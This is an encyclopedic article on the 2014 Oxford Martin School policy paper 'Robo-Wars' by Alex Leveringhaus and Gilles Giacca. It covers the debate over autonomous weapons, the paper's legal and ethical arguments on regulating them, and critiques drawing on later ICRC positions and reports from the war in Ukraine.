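# "Robo-Wars: The Regulation of Robotic Weapons" (2014) by Alex Leveringhaus and Gilles Giacca

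## The debate before the paper and how the paper was written, 2012 to 2014

*Robo-Wars: The Regulation of Robotic Weapons* is a 32-page policy paper on armed military robots. The Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary research institute at the University of Oxford, published it around 1 December 2014. In it, the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus and the international lawyer Gilles Giacca ask whether such weapons are legal, whether they are ethical, and how states should regulate them. They define a robotic weapon as any armed robot with no operator inside it. This includes remotely piloted aircraft systems (RPAS), commonly called drones, and autonomous weapons, which can attack a target without further help from an operator once programmed. Leveringhaus and Giacca reject both a general endorsement and a general ban, and want case-by-case regulation.

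### The law of war and the forum in Geneva

Much of the argument depends on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main texts are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols, and many of its rules also bind states as customary law. IHL allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers and destroy military objects, and an attack that also kills civilians can still be lawful. But it limits whom soldiers may attack and which weapons and methods they may use.

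Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the rule also protects combatants who are surrendering or otherwise out of the fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. There is also a duty that falls on states long before any battle: Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges them to check whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this check an Article 36 review. (A British NGO that works on weapons has taken the article's number as its name, which is a nuisance for readers. Below, "Article 36" on its own means the NGO.)

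The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty and part of IHL. The parent treaty contains general provisions, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons. Protocol IV, for example, bans blinding lasers. States can add a protocol when a new kind of weapon worries them, so the CCW was an obvious place to discuss autonomous weapons. It had 118 parties in November 2014, according to the *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014). All five permanent members of the Security Council are parties, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) pointed out.

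The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol, or even the mandate for another round of talks. Any decision they reach has the consent of the major military powers, but the process is slow. According to *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014), the United States, Russia and China generally dominate the forum, and the parties often talk for years before they agree to put an issue on the agenda.

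### From the call for a ban to the first experts' meeting

Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012, as the group recalls in *Killer Robots* (2013). As late as October 2012, almost no government had made a public statement on such weapons outside military planning documents.

The larger public debate began on 19 November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that the advocacy group Human Rights Watch produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The two organisations sorted robotic weapons by the part a human plays. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a human command. One with a human on the loop selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. One with the human out of the loop does so without any human intervention. They used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean out-of-the-loop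 weapons and any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. No such weapon existed yet, but some military and robotics experts expected one within 20 to 30 years.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic asked all states to prohibit the development, production and use of these weapons through a binding international treaty and national laws. They also asked states to review technologies and components that could lead to such weapons from the beginning of development, and asked roboticists to write a professional code of conduct. They argued that a machine could not apply distinction or proportionality and would feel no compassion, that leaders would find it easier to go to war if their own troops were safe, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a robot's unlawful killing.

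In April 2013 a coalition of NGOs coordinated by Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for this ban, according to the organisation's *Shaking the Foundations*. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield and one of the campaign's best-known voices, expected autonomous weapons within the decade, according to The Guardian's *Killer robots must be stopped, say campaigners*. That was much sooner than the experts in *Losing Humanity* expected.

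Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur (an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council), asked for something more limited. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, discussed "lethal autonomous robotics", weapon systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. He wanted every state to declare a national moratorium on at least their testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use until states had agreed on an international framework.

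Meanwhile, a high-level panel of experts from fields including robotics, military operations and philosophy would take stock of the technology, judge whether existing law was adequate, and propose a framework. It would report within a year. Heyns also asked states to be as open as possible about their weapons reviews, or at least about the procedures they follow. Leveringhaus and Giacca later summarised his proposal as a halt to research and development. This is slightly imprecise because Heyns's list does not mention research, though the words "at least" allow for other items.

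Heyns presented the report in Geneva on 30 May 2013 and asked for a "collective pause". According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, this was the first time states had discussed the issue in an international forum. In November the 117 parties to the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May, which was fast by the CCW's standards. Before the meeting, the European Parliament passed a resolution in favour of a ban.

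Delegations from 87 countries met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, along with UN bodies, the Red Cross, campaigners and academics, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*. Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called it "the first multilateral meeting ever held" on autonomous weapons in her *Report on Activities* (2014). Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the meeting, and UN Geneva (2014) reported record attendance. The meeting was informal and could not bind anyone. It ended without a formal outcome statement, and the chair circulated a four-page summary, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014).

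Most of the agreement that emerged was on the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36 had been promoting it since at least April 2013, as a positive duty on states to keep individual attacks under human control. At the meeting Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland spoke strongly for such a requirement. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, in *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, saw the phrase as the primary common ground. Both Article 36 and Reaching Critical Will wanted agreement on it, however, and the chair's draft summary also recorded that some delegations thought the concept needed further study. Delegates had not settled which weapons the standard would cover, and France and the United States thought it premature even to define them, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

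At the meeting, Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro also made a moral argument that does not depend on how well the machines perform. They held that taking a human life requires someone to consider that life, which Asaro thought no machine could do. Article 36 also noted that none of the 17 experts on the official panels was a woman.

### Leveringhaus's position in 2013

Leveringhaus appeared on BBC *Newsnight* the day Heyns spoke to the Human Rights Council. Oxford's politics department reported in *Dr Alex Leveringhaus discusses Lethal Autonomous Robotics (LARs)* that he argued attempts at a ban were unlikely to achieve much, because military technology was moving towards autonomous weapons anyway. He also thought the fears were overblown. In his view, critics talked as if armed forces would give up their targeting procedures and chain of command, which he said would mean "the military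 is going to abolish itself".

Five days later, Leveringhaus (2013) set out the case at length in *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, asking how anyone could ban a thing without knowing what it was. He defined a killer robot as a weapon with "operational autonomy" in targeting, which means only that it can carry out targeting without an operator's help. Even a landmine might meet this definition. If killer robots differ because they also sense their surroundings, analyse what they sense and decide what to do, missile defence systems already do much of this. He also accused the critics of three fallacies.

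One was to assume that armies would use these weapons everywhere and for everything. Leveringhaus agreed with the critics that machines could hardly tell combatants from civilians. But many of the systems under development, he wrote, were for targets with a fairly unambiguous "signature", such as the signals of a radar station. Whether a use was legal would depend on the task and the context, so a blanket ban looked "unjustified". The case-by-case approach in *Robo-Wars* began with this argument. His example was poor, though. He wrote that Taranis, a stealth aircraft from the British company BAE Systems, tracks radar stations and destroys them without an operator's help. Eighteen months later he and Giacca described Taranis as an unarmed test aircraft that cannot select its own targets.

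He also disputed the claim that robots make war riskless and therefore more frequent. He argued that technology is only one factor in whether a state fights. The United States had plenty of drones but still stayed out of the Syrian civil war, because it did not want a confrontation with Russia and China or lengthy nation-building.

The remaining charge was about machines with the power to decide "who lives and dies on the battlefield", to which Human Rights Watch had objected in its press release *Ban Killer Robots* (2012). Leveringhaus answered that a robot is not a moral agent, and that nobody would be justified in praising or blaming it. He argued that the question is therefore whether humans may use a robot to destroy a certain target, not whether robots may kill. He added that soldiers do not choose their own targets either, but act under orders, much as robots would act on their programming.

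The first answer seems right, but it doesn't remove the objection. A critic can grant that the robot is a mere tool and still think it wrong for humans to use a tool that kills when no one has considered the particular victim. Asaro and Heyns said something close to this in Geneva a year later. The second answer has a similar problem, because a programmer who specifies a type of target has not picked out the individual who matches it.

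He still had concerns, and closed with open questions about the contexts in which deployment would be legal, how easily an enemy could hack or reprogramme the weapons, and what might happen if the algorithms of different robots began to interact. He credited the last worry to Sharkey.

### How the paper came about

Natalie Day of the Oxford Martin School commissioned the paper. The School's policy papers are meant to apply academic research to gaps in policy, and John Beddington chaired their steering group at the time. Beddington and Ian Goldin commented on drafts, and Goldin raised the point that robotic weapons may widen the military gap between strong and weak states.

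Leveringhaus, the lead author, had trained in political philosophy at the London School of Economics. In 2014 he held a fellowship at the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC) jointly with a research post at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The Dutch research council funded his project at Delft, whose title included the words "Design for Responsibility". The paper uses the same words as the heading for one of its main recommendations. He was also preparing a book on the ethics of autonomous weapons, and had written a chapter with the Delft researcher Tjerk de Greef subtitled "a qualified defence of autonomous weapons".

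Giacca contributed the legal expertise. He coordinated the Oxford Martin Programme on Human Rights for Future Generations, held a research fellowship in the law faculty, and had advised states, international organisations and NGOs. He had published a book on economic, social and cultural rights in armed conflict and was working on a commentary on the UN Arms Trade Treaty.

Dapo Akande, professor of public international law at Oxford, was the legal consultant. He co-directed both ELAC and Giacca's programme, and had given a talk with Leveringhaus, *Killing with computers*, in February 2013. De Greef and two Delft colleagues, Maaike Harbers and Marieke Peeters, advised on technology.

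The paper's two reviewers, Matthew Waxman and Michael Aaronson, had both taken part in the debate, and neither seems a likely opponent of the paper. Heyns had cited an article by Waxman and Kenneth Anderson for the view that autonomous weapons, within proper bounds, could make war more humane. Waxman gave Leveringhaus and Giacca two ideas for keeping such weapons within the law when a conflict gradually becomes policing. Aaronson had answered Heyns's report in June 2013 with an article headlined "Robots don't kill people, it's the humans we should worry about". A sub-editor chose the headline, but Aaronson wrote in *Killer Robots* (2013), on the University of Surrey's blog, that it reflected his main point well.

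In the acknowledgements, Leveringhaus and Giacca thank Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist and the best-known defender of the idea that robots might behave better in war than soldiers do. They also thank Heyns and Sharkey, who was campaigning for the ban, as well as an officer of the Royal Air Force and several philosophers who work on the ethics of war. The people thanked did not necessarily endorse the paper, but Leveringhaus and Giacca had at least talked to people who disagreed with one another and with them.

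The access dates for the web sources in "Robo-Wars" run from June to late October 2014, so Leveringhaus and Giacca were still working on it well after the May meeting in Geneva. Yet their survey of current policy responses covers existing law, the ban and the moratorium but leaves out the CCW talks and the phrase "meaningful human control", which is odd for a paper on regulation. Oxford produced another contribution that November, when Tom Simpson and Vincent Müller argued for regulation over a ban in a memo that came out as CCW delegates gathered for their annual meeting, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Killer robots*.

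### The launch and the article in The Times

The School announced the paper on 1 December 2014 with a press release, *Robotic weapons* (2014), and a short video. In the release Leveringhaus said that robotic weapons were "here to stay" and that the technology was in danger of outpacing the rules. The next day he gave interviews to BBC Radio 4 and the BBC World Service, according to the law faculty's *Policy paper by ELAC and HRFG on Autonomous Weapons* (2014). *Wired* also ran an article on the paper.

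The timing helped *Robo-Wars* get press coverage. That same week, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, mentioned the paper in his article about it. Daily Kos' *Stephen Hawking really stirred up an AI Hornet's Nest* (2014) reproduces part of that article. Leveringhaus, who had dismissed a similar worry in 2013, told Cellan-Jones that he was particularly concerned about situations where "we remove a human being from the act of killing".

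Leveringhaus also wrote an opinion piece for *The Times*. Oxford's law faculty, in its notice *Robotic weapons* (2014), summarised it as a call for a Geneva convention to ensure the ethical conduct of wars fought with drones. If that summary is accurate, he went well beyond the paper, since a Geneva convention would be a new treaty and *Robo-Wars* does not recommend one. It asks states and armed forces to comply with existing law and to develop national and international "standards of care" for deploying robotic weapons. Leveringhaus and Giacca see even less reason for a new convention on drones, which they think raise no legal issues in principle that piloted aircraft do not.

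The faculty's sentence is only a paraphrase, and the article is behind a paywall. In the one passage that the politics department quoted, in *Dr Alex Leveringhaus on why robotic weapons are here to stay*, Leveringhaus calls armed drones "the tip of the unmanned weapons iceberg" and predicts that military robots will soon do more by themselves. The passage doesn't mention a treaty. "Robo-Wars" does not propose a convention. Leveringhaus may have asked for one in the article, since a writer can make a bolder demand in a newspaper column than in a co-written paper, or the faculty may have exaggerated a call for "standards of care".

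## The paper on the weapons and the law

Roboticists often say that robots suit "dull, dirty and dangerous tasks", and armed forces have many such tasks. Leveringhaus and Giacca describe four military robots before narrowing the subject to weapons.

### Four machines

Dragon Runner, from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Automatika, fits into a backpack. The British army used it in Afghanistan to find and dispose of improvised bombs.

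The X-47B, which Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy, could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on one without a pilot's help. In April 2015 it also refuelled in mid-air by itself, but the Navy ended the project that year. Officials reportedly thought the design was too expensive and too easy to detect for the strike aircraft they wanted. In 2016 the Navy decided to develop a flying tanker instead, the MQ-25 Stingray, which Boeing is now producing in small numbers.

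Taranis, the British stealth aircraft, finished its flight tests in 2015, and BAE Systems built only one. Britain and France had planned a joint combat drone that would draw on Taranis, but by 2019 they had apparently cut the programme back to studies and demonstrations. In July 2026 BAE Systems unveiled a different drone, Brontanax, which is meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

Samsung's SGR-A1 is a fixed sentry gun for the border zone between the two Koreas. It has two machine guns and a gun for rubber bullets, and can identify and track a target up to 2.5 km away. According to Leveringhaus and Giacca, a human controlled it remotely, though it could in principle work alone. South Korea keeps the project secret, so the number deployed is not public.

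Only one of the paper's examples, the SGR-A1, carried a weapon. That is few for a paper on robotic weapons, and most of the machines that now choose their own targets in war are of other kinds.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Leveringhaus and Giacca use a working definition of a robot as an artificial device that perceives its surroundings and acts in them purposefully. They count a robot as a weapon if someone designed it to do harm, mainly by physical force, so they leave out cyber attacks.

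Leveringhaus and Giacca divide targeting, or the "kill chain", into five steps: observe, orient (or analyse), decide, enact and assess. In a drone strike, the camera shows a vehicle, and the crew works out what it is, decides whether to attack, fires, and checks the result. A radio link carries the pictures to the crew and the commands back to the drone. The crew is in the loop because it carries out the central steps. An autonomous weapon carries out the whole chain by itself, whether its operator is on the loop or out of it.

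Human Rights Watch excluded properly supervised weapons from its "fully autonomous" category, but Leveringhaus and Giacca count them as autonomous. A lawful weapon is therefore easier to find in their category.

Like Leveringhaus in 2013, they point to missile defence systems and argue that autonomous weapons would not be a radical break with the past. NASA's Mars rover could already find its way without constant guidance. A battlefield is much less predictable than a factory, so a weapon would need more artificial intelligence, but they expect engineers to develop it in small steps. That expectation has held up well. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), for example, describes Russian drones and missiles that navigate by camera, and notes that American Tomahawk missiles were already matching pictures of the ground in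 the 1980s.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also sees a continuum, but finds it less reassuring. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. After a human activates it, its sensors trigger the strike when something fits a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. Some ship defence guns and loitering munitions (drones that circle until a target appears) meet this definition, and so do landmines. States tried to restrict mines in 1980 and again in 1996, but in 1997 a large majority abandoned that approach and banned anti-personnel mines. Existing law may therefore not be enough for a new weapon, even if it resembles an old one.

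### Policing and combat

States use lethal force under two sets of rules, which Leveringhaus and Giacca call paradigms. IHL governs the conduct of hostilities. Law enforcement falls under human rights law, which is much stricter. Officials may use force only when absolutely necessary, for instance to arrest a suspect or quell a riot, and may kill only as a last resort to protect life.

In a place like Afghanistan, soldiers had to police as well as fight, and unrest could quickly turn into combat. A drone crew can keep the aircraft overhead, watch, and work out which rules apply. An autonomous weapon would need reprogramming as the situation changed. The paper makes two suggestions, both from Matthew Waxman. Armed forces could programme the weapon with the stricter human rights rules and leave them in place whatever happened. Or they could deploy it only where one set of rules clearly applied,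 which Leveringhaus and Giacca say should arguably mean only in the conduct of hostilities.

The stricter rules are harder for a robot to follow, although programming them sounds safe. To kill only as a last resort, a robot has to judge whether someone is about to take a life and whether anything milder would stop him, rather than just recognise a uniform. Limiting robots to the clear cases is more practical, though someone still has to predict that the case will be clear when the robot fires.

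### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

An AK-47 is a lawful weapon even if a soldier breaks the law by shooting civilians with it. Other weapons are unlawful by nature, either because they cause suffering that has no military purpose, as poison and blinding lasers do, or because nobody can aim them at a specific military target.

Leveringhaus and Giacca see no clear sign that robotic weapons cause needless suffering, unless they carry something like poison. Whether the weapons are indiscriminate is a harder question, because Leveringhaus and Giacca concede that autonomous weapons may be unable to tell civilians from combatants for the foreseeable future. But there may be no civilians on the high seas, in a desert or in outer space, and they argue that if an armed force can use a weapon lawfully in such places, the weapon is not indiscriminate by nature.

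This argument would also clear anti-personnel mines and long-range missiles with rudimentary guidance, since an army could use either in an empty desert. Yet Leveringhaus and Giacca list both as weapons that could be indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC has a stricter test, under which users must be able to comply with IHL "in all of the normal or expected circumstances". The result therefore depends on what the weapon is for. One that hunts submarines might pass, but a robot for street fighting would not pass just because it could do no harm in a desert.

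The paper's main conclusion still holds under the stricter test, since there is no reason to think every autonomous weapon is unlawful by nature, though some kinds probably are. The ICRC says using a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to "blind firing". It is particularly worried about complex swarms and machine learning that can change how a weapon works after an attack has begun. Leveringhaus and Giacca had mentioned learning algorithms as a sign of technical progress.

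### Telling people apart

Even a lawful weapon has to comply with the rules in each attack, and Leveringhaus and Giacca are much more sceptical that a robot could do this. They ask whether it could tell a child with a toy gun from a soldier with a machine gun, or a sniper lying on the ground from a wounded soldier, and whether it could see that someone wants to surrender. Civilians who join the fighting lose their protection only while they take part, and human soldiers already find it hard to judge when that is. A machine might reliably recognise a missile or a radar station, but they think it "highly unlikely" that one could distinguish between categories of people.

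The ICRC adds some awkward cases. States have no agreed sign of surrender. The United States and Canada treat a white flag as an offer to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for his own gain keeps his protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he is doing so, and the two thefts would look the same on camera.

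The paper also argues that IHL puts the duty to judge a target on human beings, while the user of an autonomous weapon does not know, when he activates it, who will trigger the strike. This argument depends less on how good the sensors are. One could reply that the user could be confident in advance that a sufficiently accurate machine would strike only lawful targets. That seems right in principle, but someone would have to demonstrate the accuracy first.

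In October 2025 the ICRC wrote that, except for mines, armed forces generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and almost always with a human supervising. Reports from the war in Ukraine in 2026 describe much looser practice. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) ("It can no longer be stopped") reported that the use of AI-guided drones was growing and that jamming might be losing its effect. A drone with its own guidance can carry on without the radio link that a remote-controlled drone needs.

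According to the Molfar Intelligence Institute, Russia uses drones and missiles that lock on to targets automatically and keep homing in after they lose contact with the operator. Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that a human has chosen does not make a weapon autonomous. The institute also cites Ukrainian intelligence on drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets themselves, which would make them autonomous under that definition. On the Ukrainian side, Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it") quotes a description of software that spots a target a kilometre away even when the operator cannot see it.

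The most troubling report is Katola's (2026) August article, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. She wrote that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia computer module and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage. Her outlet, Euromaidan Press, filed the story under strikes on civilians.

None of this shows that a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian. Recognising a truck or a human figure is much easier than knowing whether the law permits an attack on it. The August strike fits the paper's doubts but doesn't prove them, because whoever sent the drone may not have cared whom it hit. The forecast has therefore held so far, but the paper gives much less attention to the possibility that armed forces would field such weapons without solving the problem.

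### Scoring lives and tanks

Proportionality raises a different difficulty because it requires value judgements. An attacker must judge how many civilian deaths are acceptable for destroying a tank or a supply bridge, and how likely an attack on the bridge is to kill people in a nearby school.

Leveringhaus and Giacca imagine a robot that uses fixed scores of 1.5 units for a civilian life and 2 for an enemy tank. If the robot predicts one civilian death, the gain of 2 exceeds the harm of 1.5 and it attacks. If it predicts two deaths, the harm is 3 and it holds fire. Now suppose the army advances on another front, so the tank hardly matters any more and destroying it is worth only 1. A single death now outweighs the gain, but the robot still scores the tank at 2 and attacks. If the tank instead becomes crucial and is worth 4, the robot still holds fire when it predicts two deaths, even though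 the gain now exceeds the harm.

Headquarters could send new scores as the battle changes, but then people there would be making the judgement, and the robot would need the radio link it was supposed to do without. Even with updates, the origin of the 1.5 would remain unexplained. IHL forbids "excessive" harm but sets no ratio for weighing lives against tanks.

A better reply is that an operator can weigh the expected harm against the advantage for a particular mission and then programme the robot to carry the mission out, much as with a precision-guided weapon today. Leveringhaus and Giacca take this seriously, but they doubt that the robot would stay within the operator's assessment. A machine that confuses civilians with combatants may do harm the operator did not account for. Circumstances also change after launch, so someone has to keep reassessing the harm and advantage, which they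 conclude would require direct human supervision.

Their answer is convincing for a long mission in a city but much less so for a ten-minute attack on warships at sea. Hughes (2020), in his Lancaster doctoral thesis *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, puts more trust in prior human decisions. He thinks machines will never be able to make the qualitative judgements that IHL requires, so the law obliges humans to make them, from the politicians who decide to use such weapons to the soldiers who launch them. On this reading, existing law is sufficient in most cases.

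The ICRC treats an attack as beginning when a human activates the weapon. Judging beforehand would require the commander to make sure, at that moment, that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, even after foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on the targets, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and preferably with no civilians present. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported on a Swedish drone that relied on a map a human had drawn. The person who draws such a map can make a judgement about a place, but not about someone who walks into it later.

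The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This is close to the paper's idea of targets with an unambiguous signature, but an object can be easy to recognise without being military by nature. A bridge, for example, is a lawful target only when destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

Leveringhaus and Giacca leave out the rule on precautions, which obliges attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. According to the ICRC, this rule may require an armed force to choose a weapon that allows human intervention instead of an autonomous one, if doing so is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians. Leveringhaus and Giacca could have used the rule as a legal argument for their recommendation that operators always be able to override the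 robot.

### Could a robot do better than a soldier?

Soldiers get these judgements wrong too. Ronald Arkin therefore argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which the paper cites, that a robot only has to do better than human soldiers, not be perfect. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait longer before it fires, and it has no fear or anger to distort its judgement. Leveringhaus and Giacca accept imperfect humans as the baseline, but they put the burden of proof on those who think machines would do better.

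That is reasonable for a new way of killing people. However, the paper sometimes treats what is unproven as if it were unlikely. It is also unclear what would count as proof. Researchers could test how often soldiers and machines mistake a bus for a troop carrier, but judgments about proportionality often have no agreed right answer to score either against.

A stronger objection to Arkin follows from the paper's account of drones. A drone crew far from the battlefield is not in danger either, and can watch for a long time before it fires. Much of the restraint Arkin expects from robots comes from taking the soldier out of danger, and remote control already does this while leaving the decision to fire to a human. His argument is strongest where the enemy can jam the link between crew and drone, as in Ukraine.

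### Who has to review new weapons

Leveringhaus and Giacca want regular Article 36 reviews for all robotic weapons. They cite as an example a British review that found the Reaper drone capable of lawful use. They also say that the duty to carry out such reviews applies to every state, whether or not it has joined Additional Protocol I and whether it makes its weapons or buys them.

This is too confident. Leveringhaus and Giacca quote Article 36 in an endnote, and it puts the duty on "a High Contracting Party". The United States, for one, has never ratified the protocol. For such states the duty would have to come from customary law, and the paper cites no state practice to show that it does. Their reason is that no state has an unlimited right to choose its weapons. A state that may not use unlawful weapons certainly needs to find out which ones are unlawful, but it could do so without the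 formal review that Article 36 requires. In 2025 even the ICRC, whose 2006 guide to reviews the paper quotes, attributed the Article 36 obligation to "States party to AP I", though it called reviews a critical tool for every state.

Autonomy also makes the reviews harder to carry out. A reviewer must be able to predict what the weapon will do, and the ICRC thinks states must repeat the review if machine learning changes how the weapon selects or attacks its targets. The ICRC doubts that reviews can be enough, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires. Since 2021 it has called for new binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people. Leveringhaus and Giacca had also found the scope for lawful use "highly limited", but they did not call for such rules.

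## The paper on ethics and regulation

A weapon can be lawful and still be wrong to use, so Leveringhaus and Giacca turn from law to ethics. They begin with risk. Because nobody can call back a bullet, anyone who uses force has a duty to consider beforehand what could go wrong.

### Technical and political risks

Remote control does well by this standard. A drone crew can consult a military lawyer or a superior if something looks odd, while a fighter pilot may have only moments to check a target. Leveringhaus and Giacca think soldiers may even have a duty to use remote control if it gives them better control than comparable weapons do. Autonomous weapons do badly, because the operator hands control to a machine that may not cope with a changing battlefield. Leveringhaus and Giacca consider the consequences "highly unpredictable" and perhaps too risky to accept.

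An enemy could also hack an autonomous weapon, deceive it with false signals, or reprogramme it to commit war crimes or attack its owners. Leveringhaus and Giacca mention that Iran claimed in 2011 to have hacked an American drone and landed it safely, which the United States at first denied. The example doesn't quite fit, because that drone was remotely piloted, the kind they regard as less risky, and an enemy can attack the radio link its crew uses to control it. A weapon that needs no link after launch might be harder to hijack, though perhaps nobody would notice if it were. Leveringhaus and Giacca write that autonomous weapons "may be more vulnerable" but offer no evidence for the comparison.

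The political risks come from inequality between states. Advanced states would gain most from robotic weapons, and weaker ones might be unable to defend themselves against remote and perhaps anonymous attacks. Their fighters would then have reason to avoid the robots and go for easier targets, by planting roadside bombs for convoys or attacking civilians. In Afghanistan and Iraq, armies with far better technology struggled against insurgents who disappeared among the population. Leveringhaus and Giacca admit that the problem already exists, though robots would make it worse.

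The philosopher Vincent Müller is less worried. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016), he argues that any new weapon makes attack safer for the side that has it, and that the risk of war falls again when the other side catches up. But he also writes that the consequences would be bad if killer robots became cheap and easy to obtain. It is hard to see how weaker states could catch up unless that happened.

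### Killing from safety

A common moral justification for killing enemy combatants is that they pose a physical threat. This seems hard to apply to a drone operator, whom the enemy cannot reach. Leveringhaus and Giacca imagine an operator in Lincolnshire who strikes insurgents while they are firing at British troops in Afghanistan. Defending those troops could justify his strikes, even though he is safe himself.

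It is much less clear that this covers the targeted killings in Yemen and Pakistan. Leveringhaus and Giacca leave open whether the people killed there posed a direct and immediate threat, and if so, to whom. They expect the question to become more pressing. One reason, which they don't give, is that the Lincolnshire case depends on having comrades on the ground to defend, and there are fewer of them as robots replace soldiers.

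Safety also affects what Leveringhaus and Giacca call the warrior ethos, which includes a willingness to face danger and make sacrifices. They want to avoid a divide between those who go out to fight and those who stay behind to operate the machines. They say armed forces should integrate the operators fully, give more weight to integrity and responsibility, and adapt their systems of recognition and reward. The last suggestion came from their reviewer Michael Aaronson. Williams (2015), in *Democracy and regulating autonomous weapons*, recalls one such attempt, a proposed American medal for drone pilots and cyber operators. Critics said it denigrated courage and self-sacrifice, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2013.

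Leveringhaus and Giacca also worry about the effect on peace. A state that can strike remotely, precisely and occasionally may do so outside established legal frameworks and with no clear end in view, until war and peacetime are hard to tell apart. It may also mistake removing threats for making peace. Bosnia and Kosovo needed large international missions to rebuild them, and weapons cannot replace such missions. The warning is sensible, though it applies equally to cruise missiles.

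### Who pulls the trigger

"Robo-Wars" gives only one paragraph to the ethical argument that Leveringhaus later developed furthest. Some soldiers have killed a great many people, but mercy, pity or abhorrence has left others unable to fire at the enemy. An autonomous weapon will fire if someone has programmed it to. Each soldier has to justify a killing to his own conscience, so "it could be argued" that if a trigger has to be pulled, a human should pull it.

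In the ethics chapter, Leveringhaus and Giacca conclude that autonomous weapons "should not be used directly against humans", and that armed forces should mostly deploy them where they are unlikely to encounter people.

The word "directly" leaves a large gap, because a weapon that targets tanks or submarines is aimed at an object with people inside. A tank crew may want to surrender, and a soldier might take pity on it. If mercy is the reason for having a human decide whether to fire, that reason applies to the crew as much as to an infantryman, and the clearest cases for autonomy would be unoccupied targets such as incoming missiles.

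Leveringhaus developed the argument in his book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). According to a review by Mark Phelps, a legal adviser in the Royal Air Force, Leveringhaus assumes for this argument that engineers have fixed every technical fault that would make the weapons unlawful. He then asks whether something of moral value is still missing when a machine replaces a person who can feel empathy. Because of this assumption, the objection would still apply to weapons with better sensors. In the article *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016), he called the replacement of human by artificial agency morally bad and wanted people to resist it.

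Leveringhaus explained why in a post on the ICRC's blog, *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict* (2017). He argued that killing is so grave that one should have the chance to reconsider it, even when the target is lawful. He accepted that sparing the target is sometimes wrong, as when a hostage-taker is threatening a small child. But a programmer acts at the start of a long chain of causes, perhaps well before the shot, and cannot change his mind at the end of it. Leveringhaus called this a "strong moral argument" against developing and deploying weapons with automated kill chains.

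### The objection to human agency

A critic can answer that enemy combatants have no moral claim not to be killed, so a machine that kills them does not violate their rights. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), Leveringhaus replies that there is more to morality than rights. Even when a soldier is permitted to kill someone, it may be better not to, especially since many combatants die merely because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time.

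The reply is persuasive, but if mercy is desirable and not owed, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Leveringhaus accepts that it might be right to use autonomous weapons if they saved enough lives, and he claims only to have raised the standard their defenders must meet. He also says little about the fact that people who can refuse an order can also do worse than they were ordered to. In the same chapter he mentions Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage among Afghan civilians.

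Another objection is that the argument comes too late, since NATO's pilots over Kosovo already flew at 15,000 feet and never saw the people they bombed. Leveringhaus answers that a pilot still has to decide whether to press the button, whereas nobody can revise the decision once an out-of-the-loop weapon is on its way.

Leveringhaus also returns to his 2013 claim that humans, not robots, decide whom to kill. He now separates the programmer's "macro-choice" to attack enemy combatants from the machine's "micro-choice" of one combatant over another. He thinks the micro-choice does not violate the victim's dignity, because a soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions doesn't pick out individuals either. Someone like Peter Asaro, who thinks that a killer must consider the life he takes, could object to the mortar as well. Leveringhaus recognizes this, but thinks the objection would support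 pacifism rather than a special case against robots.

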